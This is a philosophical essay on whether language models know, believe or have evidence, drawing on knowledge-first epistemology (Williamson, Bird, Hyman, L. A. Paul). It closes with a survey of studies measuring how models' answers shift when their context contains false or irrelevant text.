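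Bird's earlier account, in *Justified Judging* (2007), is about when a judgement is justified rather than what judgement is. Bird proposes that a judgement is justified if and only if any failure to know is due to something outside the person's mental states. More exactly, there must be a possible situation in which the person starts with the same mental states, makes a corresponding judgement and thereby gains knowledge.

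The traveller passes this test, because with an accurate guidebook, and the garden in Casablanca, he would have known. McGlynn (2012), in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, tries it on three other people:

- Ashley reads the correct time from a normally reliable watch that has stopped. She is justified, because the fault is in the watch.
- Bryan correctly guesses the time. He is not justified, because a guess would not give him knowledge in any situation.
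- Clare believes, correctly, that her ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose. On Bird's view she is no more justified than Bryan, because she relies only on the odds.

Williamson holds the stricter view that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge. On this view, the traveller and Ashley have good excuses for their beliefs rather than justifications.

Lisa Miracchi also starts from success, explaining knowledge as the exercise of a competence to know. Most similar theories start with a competence to form true beliefs, then try to say when a belief is true because of that competence. Miracchi's account is circular because it mentions knowledge in describing the competence, but Miracchi argues that this is harmless. We could compare the competence to an archer's skill. We can hardly describe that skill without mentioning hitting targets, yet the archer still exercises it when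 a gust of wind spoils a shot.

A false belief can be like the spoiled shot. The traveller has a competence to learn from books, and he exercised it on a bad book. *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem* (Miracchi 2015) discusses a more extreme case that Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen devised in 1983. A demon or malevolent scientist has secretly made someone's perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. The victim's beliefs seem as reasonable as ours, but theories that base justification on reliability imply that they are unjustified. Perhaps the beliefs seem reasonable because the victim is still exercising competences to know, in conditions that make those competences fail.

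It is harder to treat *every* belief as an exercise of such a competence. Someone who believes from wishful thinking that a lost relative is alive does not seem to be exercising a competence to know anything. Miracchi's account is compatible with several views of belief, so one of those could explain such cases. For a language model, the account would require a competence that normally yields knowledge, but not a concept of knowledge. Reliable answers about cities would be some evidence of that competence, but we would still have to settle the original question of whether those answers amount to knowledge.

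### Whether belief has work of its own

McGlynn's thesis, *Assertion and belief without knowledge*, develops accounts of belief and assertion that do not tie them to knowledge, and his 2014 book *Knowledge First?* criticises the wider knowledge-first programme. He denies that belief aims at knowledge, that believing something is treating it as known, and that rational believers are committed to treating what they believe as known.

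Part of the case for this view is that belief seems to explain people's behaviour without any appeal to knowledge. The traveller goes to Casablanca because he believes that the garden is there. We can predict his trip, and his surprise on arriving, without considering what he would do if he knew. Williamson can correctly reply that the traveller is doing what someone who knew the garden was there would do, but the explanation seems complete without that fact.

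Williamson's account of reliance can be used against him here, because it hardly needs to mention knowledge. Weatherson (2024) suggests in *Knowledge* that what matters for belief is a person's readiness to start deliberating from the proposition, while noting that this slogan needs many qualifications. We could apply that idea to a model without deciding whether the model, or anyone else, knows anything. Williamson would say that acting on knowledge is the basic case and acting on mere belief is a by-product. He may be right about why minds have beliefs, but that doesn't show that we need the concept of knowledge to identify beliefs.

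John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that ordinary belief is much weaker than philosophers assume. Mandelkern and Dorst agree in *Assertion is Weak* (2022) that belief requires relatively little confidence. If someone asks which team you believe will win the league, you can name the most likely winner even if you think it probably won't win. Nobody treats such a prediction as something they know, so belief in this weak sense can't consist in treating something as known.

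Williamson replies that the standard for "believe" varies with the context. When we ask which of several apples is red, we may pick a reddish-yellow one if the others are green. Similarly, when we ask which team you believe will win, you may choose the best of several poor candidates. But a preacher who tells a congregation to believe that Jesus can save them is asking for outright belief, not just for them to think it likely. This is a good reply because it explains both uses, but it limits the knowledge-first account to outright belief.

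McGlynn also criticises Bird's argument that belief aims at knowledge. Bird argued in 2007 that if belief aimed only at truth, nobody could complain about a true belief, yet we do criticise people who are right by luck. McGlynn answers that we can criticise something for missing a goal that isn't part of its nature. For example, people criticise rude assertions, but nobody thinks assertion essentially aims at avoiding rudeness.

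Bird's later and more interesting argument concerns a lottery with a €1,000,000 prize and a million tickets at €0.50 each. Stanley buys a ticket, which is reasonable because a ticket returns €1 on average. If he may then believe that it will lose, it seems he may throw it away, and he is certain to waste his money by a series of reasonable steps. Bird concludes that Stanley should not believe that it will lose, since he doesn't know that it will. But the odds already explain why he should keep the ticket. McGlynn, who thinks that sufficiently strong evidence justifies a belief, could say that Stanley may believe that his ticket will lose but should take account of the small chance that it won't.

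The knowledge-first approach might explain why people can't believe things at will. At a conference in 1990, Jonathan Bennett argued that every existing explanation had failed. Williamson suggested starting with the easier question of why people can't know things at will, then using the link between knowledge and belief. Bennett replied that he had managed his whole career without the concept of knowledge, and advised Williamson to do the same. Williamson's suggestion is attractive, but people may be able to choose to *treat* something as if they knew it, and his own example of a leap of faith looks rather like such a choice.

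Supporters of the approach point to the theories it has inspired, and *Knowledge-First Epistemology* calls it one of the most successful research programmes in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* surveys the theories about justified belief, the objections to them, and possible shortcomings that new theories might try to avoid.

### The limit on attributing knowledge

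Suppose Nadia gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that ChatGPT believes that the garden is in Marrakesh. This is her confidence about ChatGPT, not ChatGPT's confidence about the garden. If she accepts the entailment thesis, then in every possible situation in which ChatGPT knows this, it also believes it. So she can't consistently give more than 0.3 to the claim that it knows:

P(knows) = P(believes) × P(knows, given that it believes) ≤ P(believes)

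If she thinks that ChatGPT would be 80% likely to know, supposing that it believed, she should give knowledge 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Explaining belief through knowledge doesn't change this limit. Someone who learned what colours are by looking at red things still can't be more confident that a hidden card is red than that it is coloured.

Nadia nevertheless doesn't need a theory of belief to be confident that ChatGPT knows something. If she assigns a probability of 0.9 to its having that knowledge, she need not choose between representationalism and dispositionalism, but she must assign at least 0.9 to its having the corresponding belief, whatever belief turns out to be. She can't be confident that it knows and remain undecided about whether it has beliefs, even if philosophers continue to dispute this.

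She might also be unsure of the entailment thesis. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.9. ChatGPT can know without believing only if the thesis is false, so she can give that possibility at most 0.1. The highest probability she can give to ChatGPT's knowing then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so mild doubt about the thesis doesn't raise it much.

### Arguing from knowledge to belief

Nadia can use the same limit to argue in the other direction. If new evidence makes her 70% confident that ChatGPT knows where the garden is, she must raise her confidence that it believes this to at least 70%. Cappelen and Dever argue in this direction when they infer ChatGPT's knowledge from its answers, and its beliefs from its knowledge.

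Some evidence can raise the probability that a model knows something without raising the probability that it believes it. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 0.3 probability that ChatGPT believes a claim about Marrakesh, and a 50% chance that it knows the claim if it believes it. She therefore gives knowledge a probability of 0.15. She then discovers that its training data about Marrakesh was excellent, and raises the 50% to 90%. The probability of knowledge rises to 0.27, but the probability of belief can stay at 0.3, because she has learned about the source of the information and not about the model's attitude to it.

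To raise both estimates, Nadia needs evidence about what the model does with the information. She might find that it plans routes correctly, rejects the suggestion that the garden is in Rabat and keeps to its answer when the prompt changes. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs could reply that this shows only that the model is very good at retrieving information. The limit can't settle that disagreement, because it requires each of them to keep their two estimates consistent but doesn't determine which estimate to start from.

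Starting with knowledge is most useful when we can identify a particular way of knowing. If a robot's camera faces a closed door and the robot takes another route, we might be fairly confident that it sees that the door is closed. On Williamson's view, the robot knows that the door is closed, and so believes it. But the argument gives no independent reason to attribute a belief to the robot if one thinks that seeing *that* the door is closed already requires a belief.

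### Three ways to escape the limit

Radford denied that knowledge entails belief, and Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel find that denial plausible. If Nadia agreed, she could give knowledge a higher probability than belief, but she would still need a reason to think that ChatGPT knows anything. Jean's case would give her little reason, because even if he knows the date of Elizabeth's death without believing it, he believes many other things, including that Tom is asking him questions. His case does not show that something with no beliefs at all could know a date.

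This matters because the doubts about ChatGPT mostly concern whether it has any beliefs. If Nadia still thinks only believers can know things, she can't be more confident that ChatGPT knows where the garden is than that it has at least one belief. To avoid that limit too, she would need an account of knowledge that applies to things without beliefs. The engineers' same-state definition is one, but it implies that bricks have mathematical knowledge.

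Alternatively, she could say that knowledge requires only thin belief, which is storing something as true. She might assign a probability of 0.9 to ChatGPT having a thin belief about the garden and 0.3 to it having a fuller one, so she could assign at most 0.9 to it knowing. But few people who deny that ChatGPT has beliefs would deny that it stores information, so she would not have answered them. She would also have given up Williamson's account of belief, since a stored fact that a model never relies on would count as a thin belief but not as an outright one. Adopting the weak belief of Hawthorne and his colleagues would help even less, because it lowers the confidence a believer needs without showing that ChatGPT is a believer.

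Finally, Nadia could introduce a new concept that does not require belief, such as L. A. Paul's instrumental knowledge, which concerns the reliable, successful use of an instrument on a defined task. She can consistently assign a probability of 0.95 to ChatGPT having instrumental knowledge and 0.3 to it having beliefs. But she can't assume that whatever follows from ordinary knowledge also follows from instrumental knowledge. For example, she can learn that the garden is open from a guide who knows it, but she would need a separate argument to show that she can learn it from ChatGPT in the same way. Her probability that ChatGPT has ordinary knowledge still couldn't exceed 0.3.

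## Knowledge as the ability to be guided by facts

The engineers' definitions let a thing know a fact without believing anything, but they also credit bricks with mathematical knowledge. John Hyman's account of knowledge does without belief too, and it is much harder for a brick to satisfy. Hyman set it out in "How Knowledge Works" (1999) and developed it in his book *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015). He holds that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it. Put more exactly:

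S knows that p if and only if S can do, think, want or feel something for the reason that p.

Someone who knows that the Majorelle Garden is closed today can, for that reason, stay at the hotel, feel disappointed, or doubt a driver who offers to take her there. The same goes for any other verb that fits the sentence "Her reason for ...ing was that the garden is closed".

### Earlier accounts of knowledge as an ability

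Gilbert Ryle called "know" a verb of capacity, but he did not think that knowing a fact was the ability to do any one thing. A skater who knows that the ice is thin may keep to the edge, warn other skaters or shudder. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, reads Ryle as describing an "adverbial" capacity, an ability to do whatever one does in a certain way, in the light of the fact.

In 1982, Alan White tied knowledge more closely to answering questions. Anthony Kenny thought of it as an ability to adjust one's behaviour in indefinitely many ways in pursuit of one's goals. He also distinguished knowing something from merely containing information. If a tyrant tattoos state secrets on the shaven head of a slave who can't read, the slave's head contains the secrets, but the slave doesn't know them.

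Robert Stalnaker combines the two things that Kenny separated, defining knowledge as possessing information together with the capacity to use it. A researcher applying this definition to a language model would look for stored information and then check whether the model can use it. On Hyman's account, the researcher would need only the second step, though stored information would presumably explain the ability. On both accounts, a probe that finds "hidden knowledge" the model could never use has found information but not knowledge, just as the slave's barber could find information that the slave did not know.

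### Acting on a fact and acting on a belief

Hyman's main argument concerns people who are right by luck. In a case he takes from Jonathan Dancy, Henry watches John McEnroe beat Jimmy Connors in what he thinks is this year's Wimbledon final. The cameras have failed and the broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe is winning this year's final too. Henry concludes that McEnroe is the champion, and that his brother, who bet on McEnroe, has won £100.

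Henry has a justified true belief that McEnroe is the champion, but he doesn't know it. Hyman points out that this fact also isn't Henry's reason for thinking that his brother has won. On learning about the recording, Henry could properly say "I thought he had won because I *thought* McEnroe was the champion", but not "I thought he had won because McEnroe was the champion". Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, counts this as a reason to accept Hyman's account, since the account gets the case right without an extra condition designed for the purpose.

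Jennifer Hornsby has a similar example about Ryle's pond. A friend who wants to keep Edmund away from the middle tells him that the ice there is thin, without having any idea whether it is. The ice happens to be thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because of what his friend said, and he would have done the same if the ice had been thick.

These examples are good evidence that people can act for the reason that p only if they know that p, but they don't yet show that knowing that p *is* the ability to act for that reason.

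The account may also help with an old puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way, so why is knowledge a better guide? In *The road to Larissa*, Hyman (2010) argues that nobody can solve this puzzle while treating knowledge as a kind of belief. In *Knowledge and evidence*, Hyman (2006) claims that his account explains more than Timothy Williamson's. Hyman's account does at least describe what knowledge enables people to do, which Williamson's description of knowing as the most general factive state does not.

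### Having an ability without using it

A sleeping pianist still has the ability to play the piano. People can also have abilities that they sincerely deny having. Someone who learned to swim as a toddler and has forgotten the lessons might say that he can't swim, until he falls into a lake and finds that he can.

This gives Radford a way to explain how Jean, the unconfident examinee, could know the date of Elizabeth's death without believing it. According to *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief* (Antognazza, 2020), Hyman defines believing something as being disposed to act, think or feel as one normally would if one knew it. Someone can have an ability without being disposed to use it, so Jean might be able to use the date but be disposed not to, because he takes it for a guess.

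It is less clear that Jean has the ability. His memory of the date explains his answer, but what explains an action need not be the person's reason for it. If Edmund stops skating because he is too drunk to stand, his drunkenness explains why he stops, but it isn't his reason for stopping. To be guided by the date, Jean would have to be able to do something for the reason that Elizabeth died in 1603, such as work out when her successor came to the throne. It is doubtful that he could do that while thinking the date was probably wrong. Kate, who panics in her exam, is a better example, because she could use the date in all the normal ways once she calmed down.

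Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel similarly treat knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. They were responding partly to David Annis, who complained in 1977 that critics of the entailment thesis had no alternative to it.

They add that someone with enough capacity for knowledge probably has at least a little of the tendency. The characters in their survey are therefore clear cases of knowledge and borderline cases of belief. The same would be true of a language model that uses a fact under some prompts and ignores it under others. But a model that uses the fact under nearly every prompt has the tendency as well as the capacity, so better evidence of knowledge is also better evidence of belief. Someone could say that such a model knows without believing only if they thought belief required more than the tendency, such as a feeling of conviction.

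Campbell suggests another way that knowledge might not involve belief. Abilities usually rest on something, as the ability to speak French rests on understanding French words. Campbell thinks a person's ability to be guided by the fact that pangolins are endangered rests on her belief that they are. But he thinks her knowledge of what she is *doing* rests on an intention instead.

If someone asks her why she is going to the bar, she will say that she wants a drink, which is a reason for going, not evidence that she is going. If she then absent-mindedly walks home with her housemate, she will say "I meant to go to the bar", not that she believed she was going because all the evidence suggested it.

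If Campbell is right, the entailment thesis is false, but only for knowledge of one's own intentional actions. A model's knowledge of where the garden is would still require belief, but an agent's knowledge that it is booking a ticket might not, if the agent has intentions.

### Paul's instrumental knowledge

L. A. Paul also connects knowledge with what a system can do, but keeps a version of the belief condition. In 2024 Ilker Yildirim and Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which is made up of abilities such as summarising an article, and that this might give them some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. In "Knowledge in Animals and Machines" (January 2026), Paul sets conditions for instrumental knowledge that parallel the traditional ones. What the system knows must be true, and the system must have an "instrumental belief" in it and be reliable at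 the task.

Paul keeps belief but redefines it, so instrumental knowledge still involves belief in some sense. A defender of the entailment thesis can therefore accept that models have instrumental knowledge.

Reliability depends heavily on how we define the task. Simhi and colleagues found that a new prompt can make a model miss a question it had always got right, so a model may be reliable at answering a question in its usual wording but less reliable at answering it in any wording. A question and its reverse, like those Calderon and colleagues asked about Oasis, also count as two tasks. A model could therefore have instrumental knowledge for one and lack it for the other, although the same fact answers both. That is a fair description of how models behave, but ordinary knowledge doesn't usually divide this way.

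The step from instrumental to worldly knowledge depends on models having world models, meaning internal representations of how things are arranged and affect one another. Othello-GPT is evidence that a text-trained network can have one, since altering its internal representation of the board changed its moves. But good performance on a task doesn't show that a system has an accurate world model, so researchers have to look for one separately. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the turns taken in New York taxi journeys. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its outputs contained streets that don't exist. When they closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. This was a small, purpose-built network, so the result is weak evidence about what today's leading models contain.

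In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to the 2024 proposal, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that no amount of prediction could produce worldly knowledge. They imagine lights appearing on a wall in the order green, yellow, red. An observer can learn to predict the next colour without realising that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or knowing what would change the sequence. They add that "instrumental knowledge" is a misleading name, because psychologists use it for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions.

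The example shows that a system can predict without understanding causes, but it doesn't rule out a predictor acquiring that understanding, especially from data that includes written explanations of traffic lights. The objection is also weaker against coding agents, which get evidence about the effects of their own actions when they run a program, see it fail, change a line and run it again.

### Testing whether a model is guided by a fact

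Facts about the Majorelle Garden could guide a text-only model through texts, even though the model has never had any contact with the garden. A traveller who reads on the garden's website that the garden is closed can stay away because it is closed. The fact guides her through the text, because the website would have given different information if the garden had been open. For a model to be guided in the same way, the text must depend on the fact like this, and the model must use the text as information about the garden, not just repeat its words.

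Researchers could test how a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing which other answers change. Suppose a model is planning a visitor's week in Marrakesh. Researchers could add a notice to its context saying that a garden is closed, then ask questions that don't mention the closure, such as what the visitor should do on Tuesday morning. They could also alter the model's weights to change where it places the garden.

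| Change | A model that uses the information | A model that only repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice says that the garden is closed all week | Removes the garden from the plan and advises against buying a ticket | Answers "closed" when asked, but leaves the garden in the plan |
| A notice says that a different garden is closed | Leaves the plan alone | May change the plan because the word "closed" has appeared |
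| Altered weights place the garden in Rabat | Also changes the nearest airport and the train times | Changes only its answer about where the garden is |

Some results of this kind already exist. The model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed only some of its related answers. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested several editing methods on thousands of facts to see whether related answers changed too. For example, if an edit gives a man a new father, the model's answers about his siblings should also change. The methods mostly failed to produce these changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

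A failure after editing is hard to interpret because the edit may be at fault. The model may have been able to use the original fact, but the researchers may have changed only one of the places where it was stored. Changing the context is a fairer test, though with both methods success is more informative than failure.

The closure notice may also be false. If it is, a model that removes the garden from the plan is using information skilfully, but it isn't guided by a fact, just as Edmund wasn't guided by any fact about the ice. To test whether an agent responds to the garden's actual opening hours, researchers could give it two sources, the ticket office's live page and an old blog post, and wait for the hours to change, which only the live page would reflect. An agent that consistently followed the live page, wherever it appeared in the context, would be responding to the fact through a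 source that depends on it, whereas an agent that followed whichever text came last would not.

### Whether the ability presupposes knowledge

Nadia can stay at the hotel for the reason that the garden is closed. One could object that she can do this only because she already knows it is closed, which would make the ability a result of her knowledge. Longworth notes an asymmetry that supports the objection. If Nadia hadn't heard about the closure, her ignorance would explain why she couldn't act for that reason, but her inability to do so wouldn't explain her ignorance.

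John Cook Wilson's view of knowledge would explain the asymmetry. He held that knowing a fact you aren't thinking about means having the capacity to bring it to conscious awareness. Longworth compares this with a remark of Aristotle's about sight. Sight makes nothing and only shows us what there is to see, but we would hardly move without it. Similarly, knowledge might only make facts available, while a separate capacity lets people act on them. Longworth finds nothing in Ryle that settles whether this view or Ryle's own is right.

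The objection is serious for Hyman's definition but less so for the test. If only knowers can be guided by a fact, then guidance is evidence of knowledge, whichever is more basic. But if knowing a fact means being able to become conscious of it, as Cook Wilson thought, then a model without consciousness knows no facts, however well it plans. Its success in the test would count as guidance by a fact only if such guidance didn't require consciousness.

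Williamson objects to the word "can" in the definition. A man whose eyes are open can close them, notice that they are closed, and act for that reason. So it seems that he can act for the reason that his eyes are closed, even though they are open and he therefore doesn't know that they are closed. Hyman replies that nobody can act for the reason that p unless p is true.

Longworth suggests a case that this reply doesn't cover. Someone indoors doesn't know that it is raining, but could easily look out of the window. The natural answer is that she can't yet act on the fact that it is raining, though she could acquire that ability. A chatbot with web search is in the same position if it could look up whether the garden is open but hasn't done so. A model that recalls a stored fact only after some reasoning is more like a person searching her memory, since it gets nothing new from outside. It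 is reasonable to say that this model knew the fact all along.

### Whether a tool can have reasons

Even a model that passed every test might not be acting for reasons. Goddu and colleagues compare language models to maps and abacuses. It takes knowledge to make and use a map, but the map doesn't know the way home. They hold that models are tools that perform our tasks and none of their own, and are not agents of any kind. If they are right, a fact can't be a model's reason for doing anything.

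A model that changes its plan when a garden closes is more like a satnav than a map. A satnav finds a new route when a road closes, but few people would insist that it has reasons, so changing course in response to information isn't enough for having them. But performing other people's tasks doesn't prevent someone from having reasons. A hired guide takes tourists where they want to go, and her reason for turning left is that the bridge is closed. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the guide also has interests of her own, such as getting paid. The real disagreement seems to be about whether having reasons requires such interests, and better planning by models wouldn't resolve it.

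A more demanding objection is that only rational agents with a full set of concepts have reasons, which would exclude most animals. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular contexts, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality". An animal might use a piece of information when dealing with a rival without being able to use it anywhere else. For the reason to be the animal's own, the animal must be able to make mistakes, and the reason must fit into a wider pattern of its behaviour. The animal need not be able to combine the information with everything else it knows.

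This is a good reply to the demand for full rationality, and it suits the uneven abilities of language models. But it doesn't answer Goddu and colleagues. They think knowledge develops through the activity of living organisms with needs, so they can accept that animals have knowledge.

### Whether the account admits too much

Hyman's account excludes the thermostat more easily than a definition based on states does, because a thermostat can do only one thing when the room is cold, whereas Kenny's knower can adjust in indefinitely many ways. Piccinini and Hetherington add a further restriction, that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how that includes representing the fact, grounding the representation in the fact itself and using it to guide action when needed. They have the nervous systems of organisms in mind, but a robot with a camera might meet the same conditions.

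Luck is a harder problem. *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014) argues that some people who are right by luck can act for the reason that p, when the fact itself causes their belief. The driver who sees the only real barn in a district of painted fronts may be an example. If she stops to photograph the barn, it is natural to say that her reason was that there was a barn there, but many philosophers deny that she knew there was. Campbell isn't persuaded by objections of this kind. Buckareff (2016), reviewing Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, finds the account attractive but has doubts that draw on such criticisms.

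A language model could be in the driver's position. Suppose it learned where the garden is from the one accurate page among a hundred travel sites that mostly invented their addresses. It could then book flights and plan routes as well as a model that learned the location from careful sources, and no test of its answers about the garden would distinguish the two. Anyone who denies that the driver knows would therefore have to inspect the training data, as well as the answers, to decide whether the model knows.

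## Evidence as knowledge, and what a language model's evidence is

Someone who knows that a bridge is closed can use that fact as evidence that the drive to the airport will take longer than usual. Timothy Williamson holds that a subject's total evidence is exactly what the subject knows, a thesis known as E=K. If he is right, whether ChatGPT ever has evidence for its answers depends on whether it knows anything.

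### The argument for E=K

The argument has three steps:

1. Evidence consists of propositions.
2. Only propositions that the subject knows can be part of the subject's evidence.
3. Every proposition that the subject knows is part of it.

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson supports the first step by listing what evidence does. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, makes hypotheses more or less probable, and is what good explanations explain. In a courtroom, the proposition that the victim's blood is on the knife conflicts with the suspect's story, but the knife itself can't be inconsistent with anything.

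For the second step, Williamson argues that evidence must be true, because false evidence would rule out true hypotheses. It must also be available to the subject, since fingerprints that nobody has found are not yet part of the detective's evidence. He takes the relevant kind of availability to be knowledge. This is the easiest part of the argument to resist, because a true and well-supported belief might seem to be enough. Bird reaches the same conclusion in *Evidence and Inference* by arguing that evidence is whatever allows us to extend our knowledge by inference. On this account, a true belief about the time based on the stopped clock isn't evidence, because someone who infers from it that the train has left doesn't come to know that it has.

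The third step rejects the common view that evidence includes only what people perceive or otherwise know without inference. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, points out that prosecutors cite DNA matches as evidence and climate scientists cite the warming of the oceans, although people discover both by inference. In *Evidence and Knowledge* (2011), Clayton Littlejohn defends the more cautious position that only truths can be evidence and that everything we know without inference is evidence.

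Other critics reject the first step. *On Williamson's Account of Propositional Evidence* (Logins, 2013) argues that treating evidence as what hypotheses explain has counterintuitive consequences. In Kelly's example, when you have a headache, the pain itself seems to justify your belief that you have one, and a pain is not a proposition. This exception is plausible for people, but it gives a language model additional evidence only if the model has sensations.

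E=K also gives a simple definition of how probable a hypothesis h is on someone's evidence. If K is the conjunction of everything the person knows, then:

P(h on the evidence) = P(h | K) = P(h and K) / P(K)

This evidential probability is different from confidence. As Williamson notes, a consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier may be certain that the Holocaust never happened, but the claim is still improbable on the denier's evidence. Similarly, a model asked about a bridge can give the word "closed" a probability of 0.99 even if its evidence doesn't support the claim that the bridge is closed.

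### A notice about a bridge

Suppose a driver asks a model whether she can use a bridge, and the model's context includes a notice in which the council says that the bridge is closed. If the model can know things, and the notice is accurate and comes from a reliable source, the model can learn from it that the bridge is closed. This fact is then part of its evidence, so the evidential probability that the bridge is closed is 1.

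Now suppose that the notice is false because a clerk named the wrong bridge. The model can't know that the bridge is closed, because it is open. It knows only that the notice says so. Say that the bridge was as likely to be closed as open before the notice appeared, and that such a notice would appear with a probability of 0.9 if the bridge were closed and 0.05 if it were open. Then:

P(closed | notice) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.475 ≈ 0.95

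So the model has strong but misleading evidence. The figure would also be 0.95 if the clerk had picked a bridge at random and happened to be right, because the model would then have at best a true belief, not knowledge.

The text in the context is identical in all these cases, so the model's activations can be identical too, and the model may have no way of telling whether its evidence includes the closure or only the notice. Williamson accepts this consequence, since he thinks people can't always tell whether they know something. He adds that rival theories have the same problem, because even if evidence consisted of what we observe in our own minds, we would often be unsure what it was.

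That reply is less convincing for a language model. We could say its evidence is only that its context contains certain text, which researchers can read exactly. The probability would then be 0.95 in every case. An engineer deciding how the model should respond might prefer this answer, since a model that can't tell the cases apart can't respond to them differently.

E=K also implies that a known fact can be evidence for itself. Brown (2022), in *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn*, objects that it sounds wrong to cite a proposition as evidence for itself. If the driver asked for evidence that the bridge was closed, "The bridge is closed" would be a useless reply, but it could still be true. Williamson (2022), in *Theorizing about evidence*, compares the objection to complaints about the standard account of valid arguments, which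 also has odd-sounding consequences, such as that every statement validly follows from itself, though nobody would offer that as an argument.

### What could count as a model's evidence

A model's answers depend on its training text, its weights, its current context and any reasoning it has already written. On E=K, none of these is automatically evidence.

The training text contains falsehoods, and the model usually can't consult it after training. Similarly, a person may have learned the date of a battle from a textbook she has since forgotten. Her evidence includes the date if she still knows it, but no longer includes the fact that the textbook gave it. If a model knows where the Majorelle Garden is, the garden's location is part of its evidence, even if the model can't identify any page that mentioned it.

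The weights are numbers, so they are more like the knife than like the proposition about the blood. A researcher who knows that changing certain weights changes a model's answers can use that fact as evidence about the model, but the model doesn't have this evidence unless it knows the fact too. The weights may store much of what a model knows, as a brain stores much of what a person knows, but people don't use the state of their brains as evidence that Paris is in France.

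The context is the best source of evidence, because the model can at least be right about what the text says. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of "knowledge conflict": between the context and what the model has stored, between parts of the context, and between stored items that lead to different answers when the wording of a question changes. On E=K, knowledge can't conflict in these ways, because whatever is known is true and truths are consistent with each other. If one notice says the bridge is closed and another says it is open, the model can know that both notices exist, but it can't know that both are right.

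If the second notice is independent and just as reliable as the first, the probability that the bridge is closed returns to 0.5. Even if the first notice was accurate and the model had learned from it, the probability falls from 1 to 0.5 if the second notice destroys that knowledge. Adding evidence alone can never lower a probability of 1, but Williamson allows this fall because people can lose knowledge, and therefore evidence.

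A model's earlier reasoning can add to its evidence if that reasoning led to knowledge. If the model correctly worked out from a timetable that a bus arrives at 4:10, it can use that time to plan the rest of a journey. If it misread the timetable, its evidence includes at most that it *wrote* "4:10". That is weak support for the time, and repeating the figure in later steps doesn't make it stronger.

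All of this assumes that models know things. If a system knows nothing, E=K implies that it has no evidence, including for its own answers. It might still answer correctly almost every time, and a person could use its answers as evidence, as we use the reading on a thermometer. But the system itself would not have good evidence that the bridge was closed. Anyone who accepts E=K and the entailment thesis but denies that ChatGPT has beliefs must accept this conclusion.

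### How models respond to the text they receive

Researchers can test how supplied text changes a model's answers without settling whether the model knows anything. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models science questions with various kinds of text, and asked the models to state their confidence. The results were as follows:

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
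|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Good evidence for the right answer | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Evidence about a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False statements | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| The right answer reached by luck | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

The models responded well to good evidence, but text about a different question, which should have made no difference, lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. The confidence figures are hard to interpret because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer may have changed with the text. The fall in accuracy is easier to interpret, though it was small for GPT-4o.

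In the last row, the text gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. The models often adopted the answer, which raised their accuracy, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the models handle unreliable evidence badly. That seems too harsh, because a vague memory is some evidence and the models were no more confident than they had been without any text.

Newer models can also readily accept a false statement. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that wrong answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. However, the prompt in this version also included a statement that a new source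 disagreed, so the earlier answer may not have caused the whole difference.

If a model knows that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, its evidence rules out any incompatible answer. A sentence naming someone else should change its answer only if the sentence undermines that knowledge. These models therefore look far too easy to persuade, although they may have assumed that the user wanted an answer based on the sentence. Instructions made a large difference. The models followed the sentence nearly 100% of the time when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% when told to use their own knowledge. A rate of 6% suggests that a model had mostly been going along with the prompt, but a rate of 71% is much harder to explain that way.

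Models also resisted more when the subject was well known. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false one for 84.6% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. This makes sense if the model is more likely to know facts about popular subjects.

Jeripity Venkata attributes an apparent disagreement between earlier studies to the quality of the false text. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted them about 96% of the time. Fluency is a reason to trust a passage only if fluent passages are more likely to be true, which is doubtful when a language model can write fluently in support of anything.

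Even unrelated text can interfere with a model's use of what it has stored. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models given an irrelevant passage disregarded their trained answers in over 60% of cases. In another study, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible falsehood.

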